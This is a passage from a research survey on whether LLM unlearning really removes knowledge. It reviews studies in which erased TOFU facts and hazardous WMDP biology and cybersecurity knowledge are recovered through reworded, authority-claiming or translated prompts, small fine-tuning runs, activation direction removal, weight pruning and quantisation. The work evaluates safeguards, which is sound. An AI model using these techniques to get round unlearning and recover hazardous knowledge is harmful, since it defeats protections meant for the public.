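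Their main standard measure was forget quality, the p-value from TOFU's statistical comparison with a retrained model. A score near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference.

The researchers tested the attack on the models that had unlearned two authors, using the 40 questions about those authors. A second language model reworded each question in eight general forms, such as role-play, a claim of authority, multiple choice or a passage to complete, and revised attempts that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

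| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Average leak rate | Leak rate, multiple choice | Leak rate, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% | – | – |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
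| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | – | – | – |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | – | – | – |

NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored between 0.919 and 0.999 on forget quality for every number of authors, yet all three leaked on about three-quarters of attempts. Claims of authority and fake system instructions had the highest leak rates, at 82.5% to 90%. A question that leaked from one method was only slightly more likely, if at all, to leak from another, so a set of prompts that works against one method may miss leaks in another.

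Gupta and colleagues did not attack SPUL and ICUL, because both methods' forget quality fell almost to zero as the forget set grew. Part of this fall may be statistical, since more authors mean more questions, and a larger sample lets the test detect a smaller difference. SPUL's average ratio of answer likelihoods on the forget set stayed between 0.71 and 0.72 while its forget quality fell. For the same reason, a high score on only 40 questions is fairly weak evidence that a model matches the retrained one.

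### What counts as a leak

Some of the leaks are unmistakable. The SimNPO model with a forget quality of 0.999 gave one forgotten author's birthplace word for word.

But a threshold of 0.2 also counts partial answers, and sometimes wrong ones. The SimNPO model's reply to a question about the same author's parents described the father as an architect and the mother as a journalist. The judge model scored this reply 0.739, although the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. Another reply contained the right answer but scored 0.190, just too low to count. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven.

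Gupta and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between the judge's scores and ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording a reply shares with the reference answer. This is limited evidence that the judge is accurate. A wrong answer in the same sentence pattern as the reference also shares much of its wording, so both measures could be wrong about the architect and the journalist.

The results lack a comparison with a model retrained without the two authors, which would show how often fluent guesses cross the threshold. If they did so half the time, NPO's leak rate of 72.8% would correspond to real recovery on about 46% of attempts, and the original model's 87.5% would correspond to 75%. Unlearning would still look leaky, but it would have achieved more than the raw rates suggest.

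Rewording may also explain less of the leakage than the headline result suggests. One of the eight forms was close to a plain request for a full factual answer, and it produced leaks at rates of 77.5% to 82.5%. Forget quality compares the probabilities a model gives to prepared answers, whereas the attack examined what the model wrote, and this difference probably accounts for some of the gap between the two results.

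The attack comes from *REBEL* (2026), where it recovered answers about forgotten TOFU authors from a SimNPO model 60% of the time. Against a model trained with gradient difference, it raised leakage only from 1.75% to 8.25%. This low leakage may reflect damage to the model rather than strong protection, since gradient difference left Che and colleagues' model almost unable to write, and a model in that state leaks very little.

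### Worked examples and the form of the answer

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and their version of LLMU, which combined gradient ascent on the forget set with a retain term. They reworded multiple-choice questions in several ways and also tried putting five answered questions on another subject before the real one. The table shows the results on WMDP-Bio, where the original models scored 66% and 71%. An answer counts as usable if it picks an option.

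| Model and method | Plain question | Best rewording | Correct among usable answers, plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 18.5% | 22.0% | 68.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 14.6% | 27.4% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 3.0% | 37.4% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 10.8% | No meaningful recovery | 29.6% |

All the plain scores are below chance because the models often failed to pick any option. The figures imply that Llama with LLMU gave a usable answer to only about 5% of plain questions, but to about 77% of translated ones. The share of usable answers that were correct fell from 59% to 49%, so the twelvefold rise in the score came entirely from the model answering more often. Still, 49% is well above chance, which shows that some of the knowledge survived.

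Doshi and Stickland's largest increase, 1750%, is less meaningful because Llama with LLMU rose from 1.0% to 17.8% accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, which is still worse than guessing.

Doshi and Stickland also had the models unlearn biology in general, using Wikipedia articles. In this test, the five worked examples were the most effective change for both methods on both models. The Llama models' scores rose from 12% and 14% to almost 40%, while the Zephyr models' scores only reached about the level of guessing. The best examples came from physics, chemistry and law, so they can't have supplied much biology, if any. They more likely showed the model what an answer looks like, or made the prompt look less like the forget set. Doshi and Stickland concluded that both methods teach the model a filter instead of removing information.

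Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tried to separate a model's ability to answer in the right format from its knowledge of the answer. They gave every badly formed answer the chance score of 25%, so that a model could not raise its score just by starting to answer in the right format. With plain questions on WMDP-Bio, only 40% of the RMU model's replies were one of the four letters, and about 40% of those letters were correct. ELM gave a letter 90% of the time but was right only about 30% of the time.

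They then ignored the model's written reply and took the most probable of the four letters as its answer. Accuracy was much the same, so badly formatted replies did not explain the RMU model's wrong answers.

Removing the answer letters altogether changes the result. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 models that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work. They compared the probability of each answer's full text instead of its letter, and 14 of the models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. The test shows what knowledge survives, but not what an ordinary chat user could recover by typing, because such users never see these probabilities.

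*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that multiple-choice scores can hide what an unlearned model writes when it answers freely, which is how most people would use it.

### Asking in another language

Translation is a useful test because it changes nearly every token but keeps the meaning. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers 174 combinations of language and script. After models unlearned facts through questions in one language, fewer than 20% of the alternative ways to elicit those facts were blocked as well as the one used in training. Even within one language, models that unlearned from Hindi questions in Latin letters showed weak removal when the questions were in the native script, and vice versa. The answers were in the native script throughout, so the edit depended at least partly on how the question was written.

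How much forgetting carries over from one language to another depends on the languages. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds, in three model families, that forgetting often transfers between closely related languages but can weaken greatly across scripts. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) offers the plausible explanation that transfer depends on how much the weights that hold a fact in one language overlap with those that hold it in another. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds that damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep transfers much less than forgetting does.

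An exact-match test can miss some of the knowledge that remains after erasure. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), the models' answers almost never matched many of the facts exactly, but were still clearly close to them in meaning. Gradient-ascent methods erased more but damaged neighbouring facts more than NPO variants did, and the NPO variants erased facts less consistently across languages.

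By contrast, the Microsoft study found surprisingly few leaks with translated questions. Gupta and colleagues put their 40 questions into seven languages, and 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks. The rate was 10% for German and zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

There are reasons to discount this result. The translated questions were asked without the adaptive attack. The model had also learned about the authors in English, and without a score for the original model, we can't tell whether it could ever answer in Hindi. An answer counted as a leak only if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in Arabic script would share almost no words with them, so the zeros may reflect the measure more than forgetting.

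### Which methods hold up

The best evidence that any method resists rewording comes from tests on hazardous biology questions. Jang and colleagues tested eight methods against a fixed list of changes: adding five worked examples, translating the question, rewriting it as conversation or verse, replacing its technical terms, and putting unrelated text before it. The changes brought back little of the knowledge erased by RMU, representation rerouting and a projection method called PB&J, and all three kept general ability close to the original model's. Gradient difference and three other methods also resisted the changes, but those models had lost general ability, which may partly explain this.

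Much of the knowledge erased with ELM came back when unrelated text in another language was placed before the question. The model's accuracy rose from about 30% to 57.3%, not far below the original model's 66.5%. The other unlearning methods showed no comparable change. Jang and colleagues suspect that the way the foreign text splits into tokens disrupts the patterns ELM trained the model to recognise, but they did not test this.

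Linear probes run on plain questions would not have predicted the difference between RMU and ELM. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that probes identified the correct letter with an accuracy of 0.33 for the RMU model and 0.32 for the ELM model, against 0.67 for the original model and 0.53 for SimNPO. When Jang and colleagues added the unrelated text, probes could read the answer from the ELM model but not from the RMU one. A failed probe is therefore evidence only about the wordings it was tested on.

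RMU did well on biology but leaked more than the other three attacked methods in the Microsoft study. Differences between the tests could explain this. For biology, the forget set is a large body of papers and the retain set is general Wikipedia text, so a coarse recogniser of biology is enough and will catch most rewordings. In TOFU, the forget set was 40 questions about two people, and the retain set was questions in the same style about the other 198. A recogniser then has to depend on a couple of names, because the style of question is the same in both sets. RMU also had the lowest forget quality of the four, so it had probably erased less to begin with. Finally, the attacker in the Microsoft study adapted, whereas the biology tests used a fixed list.

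### From invented authors to real knowledge

TOFU's advantage is that nobody can guess an invented author's birthplace from general knowledge. But the model learned TOFU's facts in one round of fine-tuning, from short questions and answers. Real facts appear in many pretraining documents, often in several languages and alongside related facts, which should give the model more ways to recall them than a small forget set covers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) supports this with evidence that encyclopedic facts can often be inferred from related knowledge after they seem to have been erased. In this respect, tests with invented authors probably understate how much rewording can recover.

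Other evidence on pretrained knowledge points the same way, though the reported success rates may overstate how much was recovered. *REBEL* reports success rates of 93% and 85% on WMDP-Bio against models that scored near chance on plain questions. The 93% is suspiciously high, because the original 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the studies above scored only about 65% to 71% on this test. Repeated attempts also allow for lucky guesses. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

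*Suppression is not Deletion* tests whether unlearning removes deprecated programming patterns that code models learned in pretraining. Linear probes could still distinguish these patterns from current ones after four standard unlearning methods.

The leak rates from the Microsoft study therefore shouldn't be applied to hazardous biology, where the forget sets are much broader and RMU in particular does far better. But a model can withstand reworded questions and still retain the knowledge. Doshi and Stickland recovered nothing meaningful by rewording WMDP-Bio questions for Llama with RMU, but fine-tuning the model on ordinary web text brought its score back to 72%, slightly above its score before unlearning.

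## How much fine-tuning brings erased knowledge back?

Someone who has a model's weights can undo most unlearning with small changes, such as training the model a little further, removing a direction from its activations or deleting some of its weights. They can then ask their question plainly, without having to find the right wording.

### Ten examples of harmless biology

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked three edited versions of Zephyr-7B. They made one with NPO and a retain term, and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method from which NPO derives. The third was the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. The DPO model stood in for ordinary safety training, because it was taught to prefer refusing hazardous questions to answering them correctly, with no attempt to remove the answers.

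Łucki and colleagues counted the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, so a model could be marked correct even if it would have written a refusal or gibberish. The table gives the percentage of WMDP-Bio questions answered correctly, which was 64.4% for the unedited model.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from the middle layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
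| Placing optimised text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting 0.9% to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples restored most of the knowledge each method had suppressed and lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully.

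The attack on directions changed no weights. For each layer, Łucki and colleagues took the difference between the original and edited models' average activations on hazardous questions, then projected it out whenever the edited model ran. On the RMU model, doing this in only the three layers that RMU had trained was enough for full recovery, and doing it in just one of them gave 56.7%. One would expect this, since RMU pushes all forget-set text toward the same vector. NPO and DPO had spread their edits across more of the network, and removing a direction at a single layer got those models no higher than about 38%.

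Because an attacker might not have the original model, Łucki and colleagues also estimated the directions from the RMU model alone, by comparing its activations on hazardous and harmless text. Accuracy still rose to between 52.5% and 54.6%, about two-thirds of the way back to the original model's accuracy.

The results favour unlearning over safety training less clearly than unlearning's advocates had hoped. RMU was the most resistant to reading answers from the middle layers, but every other attack recovered more knowledge from it than from DPO. NPO resisted those other attacks better than both, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign of deeper unlearning. But NPO also reduced the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for RMU, so some of its resistance may come from damage to the model. The training data also differed, since RMU used documents and the other two used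 multiple-choice questions.

A model can also recover its score without becoming usable. With the optimised text placed before the question, the RMU model often picked the right multiple-choice letter, but its written answers were frequently wrong and overconfident.

### Recovery or new learning?

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, so when the RMU model's score rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, it answered about 400 more of them correctly. Ten passages of harmless biology cannot contain 400 answers about hazardous biology, so the model must have had nearly all of those answers already.

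The argument can be made more exact. Let *A* be the answers, *W* the unlearned weights, *D* the fine-tuning text and *W*′ the weights after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning computes *W*′ from *W*, *D* and some random numbers that have nothing to do with *A*, so

I(*A*; *W*′) ≤ I(*A*; *W*) + I(*A*; *D* | *W*).

The last term is the information about the answers that the text adds to what the weights contain. If it is close to zero, fine-tuning can make stored knowledge easier to use but cannot add much to it. Łucki and colleagues chose text with little overlap for this reason.

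For NPO and DPO, the ten examples were multiple-choice questions with correct answers, so they probably taught the model how to answer in that format. But learning the format alone would give a score of 25%, the same as guessing. Practice with the format may explain how the answers became available again, but it doesn't explain where they came from unless the weights still held them.

Long fine-tuning on the erased topic teaches the model that topic, whether or not it knew it before. Even a model that never knew any virology would improve after training on thousands of virology papers, so the final score is weak evidence of how much knowledge remained after unlearning.

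*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned several Llama 2 models on TOFU's forget set, which contains the answers that unlearning was meant to remove. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know" regained the answers rapidly, and faster than a model retrained without them could learn them. Because the retrained model was learning the answers for the first time, this difference suggests that the unlearned models had kept some of the knowledge. The paper's own method slowed recovery but did not match the retrained model. A stricter test is to fine-tune a model on some of the forgotten facts and ask it about others.

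### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Łucki and colleagues tested one model from each method, using attacks partly designed for it. Che and colleagues ran a broader comparison, testing eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against eleven attacks. Five of the attacks add text to the question. The other six change the model itself: two add a learned disturbance to its activations, one deletes the 15% of weights that seem least important, and three fine-tune it on biology papers or on Wikipedia.

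RMU with latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during unlearning to make the edit withstand such disturbances. Representation noising pushes activations on harmful text toward random noise. TAR (tamper attack resistance) trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

| Method | WMDP-Bio, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
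| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Che and colleagues ranked the methods by an unlearning score. They subtracted the drop in general ability from the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy, then divided by the drop that would bring WMDP-Bio accuracy down to guessing. A perfect method scores 1. Representation rerouting came first with 0.96. Prompt attacks barely changed its WMDP-Bio accuracy, but tampering raised it from 26% to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. The score is computed before any attack, so a method can score well even if its edit is shallow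 and easily undone.

TAR was the only method that withstood tampering, with an accuracy of 36% afterward, and only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised its accuracy by more than ten points. But the TAR model could no longer write fluently and its unlearning score was 0.09, so Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable". Lost fluency doesn't by itself protect knowledge, though. The gradient difference model wrote almost as badly, and tampering raised its accuracy to 67%.

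In the fastest recovery, a single training step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The paper's headline figure is 16 steps, but its appendix lists four of the nine runs at 25 to 50 steps. This doesn't affect the single-step result, which is also better evidence that the knowledge survived, because some of the other runs trained on papers from the forget set and could have retaught it.

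### Using tampering to predict prompt attacks

Tampering tests may also be useful to a company that keeps its weights private and lets users only send prompts. Nobody can try every prompt, so failing to find one that recovers erased knowledge doesn't prove that none exists. Che and colleagues tested whether tampering with a model could give a warning before anyone finds such a prompt.

The researchers used 65 models, mostly versions saved at different stages of unlearning. Models vulnerable to disturbed activations, deleted weights or fine-tuning on Wikipedia also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers gave a cautious upper estimate of how well prompt attacks could do. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two such fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks.

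A prompt can affect a model's answer only by changing its activations, and someone who edits the activations or weights directly has far more freedom. If that person recovers little erased knowledge, someone who can only write prompts will probably recover less. This pattern has been observed but isn't guaranteed, because a short fine-tuning run is only one of many possible edits, and a clever prompt could recover more.

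As a harder test, UK AI Security Institute staff on the project ran a prompt attack that the other researchers could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, but those for deleting weights and for fine-tuning on Wikipedia persisted. When the researchers switched to the institute's own biology test and corrected for each model's WMDP-Bio score, most of the remaining correlations were weak. Tampering results therefore predict the success of new attacks on the same knowledge better than they predict performance on a different test.

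The practical gain is also modest. Che and colleagues fitted a regression to predict each model's worst result under prompt attack. With four predictors, adding tampering results to prompt results raised the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes from 0.77 to 0.83. This may be partly because the eleven attacks overlap so much, with three underlying factors explaining 89% of the variation in their success. The 65 models all descend from one Llama model, and many are neighbouring versions from the same run, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests.

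### Benign relearning

Retain-set examples are convenient for researchers, but an ordinary attacker would use public text. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on text loosely related to the forgotten topic that did not answer the test questions, a procedure they call benign relearning.

For hazardous biology, the researchers picked 15 questions, found public articles on the same subjects and had a GPT model write general paragraphs from them. They then asked the models 70 questions without answer options, and GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Unlearning had reduced this to 1.67 with gradient ascent, 1.09 with gradient difference and 1 with NPO. After relearning from the paragraphs, all three models scored between 5.08 and 5.2. GPT-4 judged how well each reply addressed the question and did not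 check its facts, so the scores are good evidence that the models wrote on-topic answers again but weaker evidence that the answers were right.

Hu and colleagues could verify recovery more directly with names and copyrighted text. They made a Llama 2 model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned it on passages after removing every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". The model produced her name again, with a success rate above 70% after light unlearning and lower rates after further unlearning. In another test, fine-tuning on general facts about the main characters led a model to complete passages from a novel word for word.

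A toy experiment suggests that fine-tuning on one item can bring back another if the model had strongly associated the two. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn the lists. They fine-tuned it on lists cut off at "Anthony", so it never saw "Mark" during this step. The longest-trained version produced the pair in every test when the original lists had repeated it seven times, in 97% of tests with five repetitions, in 23% with three, and in none with one.

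Fine-tuning on lists of women's names also brought the pair back 20% of the time, compared with 9% for gibberish, which suggested that the main factor was how closely the text was related to the pair.

### Same topic or same sentence?

In February 2026, Yoon, Hong and colleagues challenged that reading in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They repeated a later benchmark by Hu's group that had ranked fine-tuning texts by topic, and found that models had often been trained for more steps on the more relevant texts. When they used equal numbers of steps and counted each model's best result during training, most of the advantage disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

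They then separated the effect of topic from that of sentence form. They had a model unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors, then tested whether fine-tuning let it give their full names again. One fine-tuning set asked about the same authors' birthplaces, jobs and other details. The other asked for the full names of different authors. The second set brought back more names with every unlearning method they tried, and when the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, only the second set brought back any. On this evidence, fine-tuning on "The lighthouse at Port Corran is red" might do more to revive the colour of the Port Ansel lighthouse than fine-tuning on the name of Port Ansel's ferry would.

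The same thing happened with knowledge from pretraining. Trivia about other fictional worlds restored a model's Harry Potter answers, sometimes to the level before unlearning. Descriptions of Harry Potter's characters had little effect, even though they contained answers to five of the ten questions. The evidence is thinner for hazardous knowledge. Yoon and colleagues replaced the answers in a biochemistry text with nonsense words and still got almost complete recovery after about 24 steps, but they tested only five questions.

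Part of the cause was visible before any fine-tuning. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrases that TOFU's answers repeat. When Yoon and colleagues gave the unlearned model the start of an answer ("The full name of the fictitious author ... is"), it added the right name about 90% of the time. Rewording the forget questions in many ways before unlearning prevented this. After 50 unlearning steps on the varied questions, fine-tuning on similar sentences recovered no names.

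In the same study, models trained to refuse or to say "I don't know" stopped giving the names sooner than models trained with gradient ascent or NPO, but recovered almost all of them within a few steps of fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues likewise found NPO harder to reverse than refusal training, but RMU easier. How easily fine-tuning brings knowledge back therefore seems to depend more on the method than on whether it is called unlearning.

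Fine-tuning on a small amount of related text reliably restores erased knowledge, but unrelated text works on only some models. In their work on unlearning toward concept directions, Dang and colleagues fully restored the forgotten knowledge with a few examples from the forget set or close to it. Biology text also restored cybersecurity knowledge, and cybersecurity text restored biology knowledge, but irrelevant text failed. Łucki and colleagues found that unrelated examples did work, partly because they counted harmless biology text as unrelated. However, Doshi and Stickland undid RMU on Llama-3-8B with ordinary web text.

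### Recovery by compression

People who run open-weight models often compress them first by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values so that it takes fewer bits to store. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantisation can reverse unlearning, even though it involves no new training on the forgotten topic.

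With *N* bits per weight, a simple scheme replaces each weight *w* by

*Q*(*w*) = Δ·round(*w*/Δ), where Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N*−1).

Suppose the largest weight is 1, and unlearning has moved another weight from 0.26 to 0.29. With 4 bits, the rounding step Δ is 0.125 and both values round to 0.25, so compression removes the edit. With 8 bits, Δ is about 0.008 and the values round to 0.258 and 0.289, so the edit survives. A small edit can also survive 4-bit rounding if the weight lies near a rounding boundary. If weights are spread evenly, a change of 0.03 has about a 0.03/0.125, or 24%, chance of surviving. *QUAIL* (2026) likewise explains that when enough weights land back in their old intervals, the compressed unlearned model becomes almost the same as the compressed original.

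Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned with a retain term kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after 4-bit compression. Compression to 8 bits changed little, as expected from the arithmetic. Two 4-bit schemes more sophisticated than plain rounding gave nearly the same results as rounding.

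After one version of gradient ascent, the model scored 13.0 on reproducing the novels before compression and 75.6 after it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 89% retention, which fits a comparison with the compressed original model's score of 85.3. Compared with the uncompressed original's 99.8, retention would be 76%, which is still a large recovery.

Their retrained model, which had never trained on the forget set, is a control that many fine-tuning studies lack. Compression slightly lowered its score on the novels, from 14.3 to 13.6. Compression therefore exposes knowledge of the books that unlearning left in place, rather than creating it.

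Small changes to the weights may not survive rounding. A developer can avoid this problem by making larger ones, but these can damage the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and restricted training to the parts of the model most involved with the forget set. On the novels, this reduced the compressed NPO model's verbatim score from 66.0 to 0, but its score on related material it was supposed to keep also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient ascent, the uncompressed model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

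The failure persists in newer work. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that unlearned models kept about 13% of their knowledge of the same kind of news articles before 4-bit compression and about 54% after it.

### Newer methods in 2026

Fine-tuning still weakens newer unlearning methods, though some resist it better than earlier ones. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites a 2026 result in which Bakman and colleagues recovered forgotten knowledge with one fine-tuning step, much as Che and colleagues had in 2025. The paper also compares 12 methods by how unlearning changes the sensitivity of a model's predictions to its weights. Methods that seemed about equally good at removing knowledge could differ greatly in how much they changed inside the model.

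*BLADE* (2026) shows that a good score before an attack can be weak evidence that unlearning will last. After BLADE unlearned a set of TOFU authors, a judge model found almost no leakage about them, far less than after NPO or RMU. One pass of fine-tuning on the forget set then partly reversed the unlearning, both for BLADE and for its strongest competitor. Because the forget set contains the answers, some of this apparent recovery is new learning, and measuring how much would require a comparison with a model retrained without the forget set.

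*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports much less recovery of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge with a method that changes components of the activations that are less prominent.

These relearning results all come from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models may store the same fact in more places, which would probably make it harder to remove and easier to bring back, but these experiments can't show whether that is true. The experiments cover several model families and very different kinds of forget set, and in nearly all of them, models that kept their general abilities also recovered much of what they had supposedly forgotten.

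## How can one tell removed knowledge from hidden knowledge?

When an unlearned model's score rises after fine-tuning, either the weights still held the answers or the fine-tuning taught them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) distinguished these cases by testing models on facts that the fine-tuning left out. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the colours of 100 lighthouses. An attacker fine-tunes it on the colours of 80 of them, then asks about the other 20. Knowing one lighthouse's colour doesn't help anyone guess another's, so if the model now gets most of the 20 right, their colours must still have been in the weights.

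The test rests on a strict definition of removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer when

I(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

which means that the unlearned weights give no information about it. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had its founders acted in 1949 instead, perfectly unlearned weights would show no predictable difference. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

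Nobody can compute how much information a real network holds about the facts, but its accuracy on the held-out facts gives a lower bound. The answer to a question with four equally likely options contains two bits of information. By Fano's inequality, a model that picks the right option 66% of the time must have at least 0.54 of those bits. Accuracy of 25%, the same as guessing, gives a lower bound of zero, which doesn't rule out well-hidden knowledge.

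### Four sets of facts

Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts to forget | How the model learned them | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of 20th-century events | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| MMLU | Five of ten unrelated groups of subjects | Pretraining | The other five groups |
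| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cybersecurity questions | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| Random Birthdays | Random birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning | Some MMLU subjects |

Each dataset had five parts of 157 facts each. The models unlearned all five parts, the attacker fine-tuned them on four, and they were then tested on the fifth. To keep the facts independent, the researchers discarded about three-quarters of the WMDP questions, because many were similar and fine-tuning on one could have revealed the answer to another.

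They chose versions of each model that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained material. On all three sets of pretrained knowledge, fine-tuning brought back at least 88% of the original accuracy, whichever unlearning method they used. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent this. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, fine-tuning still recovered the held-out dates. The retain term therefore cannot be the main reason the knowledge survived.

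### Working out the recovery rate

The 88% is a recovery rate, meaning the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's. Both models first go through the same fine-tuning, because training on the question format can raise either model's accuracy.

Suppose the unlearned model scores 66% and the original 75%. The recovery rate is 66/75 = 88%. But a model can score 25% by guessing, and subtracting this from both scores gives (66 − 25)/(75 − 25) = 82%. The correction matters more when the model has recovered little knowledge. A model that knew nothing would still have an uncorrected rate of 25/75 = 33%, and one that scored 30% would have an uncorrected rate of 40% but a corrected rate of 10%.

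Deeb and Roger put the sampling error at no more than 5.5 points of accuracy, which becomes 11 points of corrected recovery in this example. They also report the best result from several training settings, which they picked using the held-out facts, and this probably raises all the scores a little. When they ran the test on a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, the model reached 31.2% at best. That is a better baseline for this dataset than 25%, because it includes any accuracy the test itself adds.

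Recovery is harder to compare between methods that suppressed different amounts of knowledge, because a model left at 40% accuracy has less room to rise than one left at 25%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* deals with this by saving a model after every pass of unlearning, running the held-out-facts test on each, and comparing models that had nearly equal accuracy before the test. The paper's own method still led to less recovery in this comparison.

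### Why inserted facts are easier to remove

The invented birthdays gave a different result. RMU's recovery rate was high again, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100% on the birthdays, models treated with these two methods recovered to an accuracy of at most about 35%, only a few points above the model that had never seen the birthdays. These two methods may therefore have removed most of the birthdays rather than hidden them.

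Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which further training can easily reverse. If so, tests with TOFU's invented authors would also make unlearning look more robust than it would be with real hazardous knowledge. The evidence comes from a single dataset, though, and a small change to that dataset altered the result. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and the test recovered the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared.

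To check whether the test can find hidden facts that a model learned by fine-tuning, researchers built a model that was certain to contain some. They taught it birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, so the facts had to be stored in the first half. Then they froze the first half and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second. Accuracy on these fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on other people's birthdays was 82%. Fine-tuning on some of the hidden birthdays quickly raised accuracy on those left out of the fine-tuning to 83%.

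The test could still miss facts that are hidden separately in a model, because exposing one would not expose the others. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), for example, an attacker who had part of the forget set recovered little beyond that part, so the paper's method may have either removed the rest or hidden each fact separately. The same relearning tests brought a model treated with a competing method back to 58% accuracy on the forget set, so they can detect at least some hidden knowledge. Skills are a bigger problem for the test, because an ability such as writing code is hard to divide into facts that can't be inferred from one another.

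### Probes and retrained image classifiers

A linear probe takes much less compute than a fine-tuning experiment. Image classifiers are good for checking what probes can show, because they are small enough to retrain without the forgotten data.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made networks forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Six methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to below 1%. They then replaced each network's last layer with a new one trained on all ten labels, keeping the rest of the network frozen. With the new layer, the networks correctly classified between 62% and 93% of images from the forgotten class, compared with 94% for the original network.

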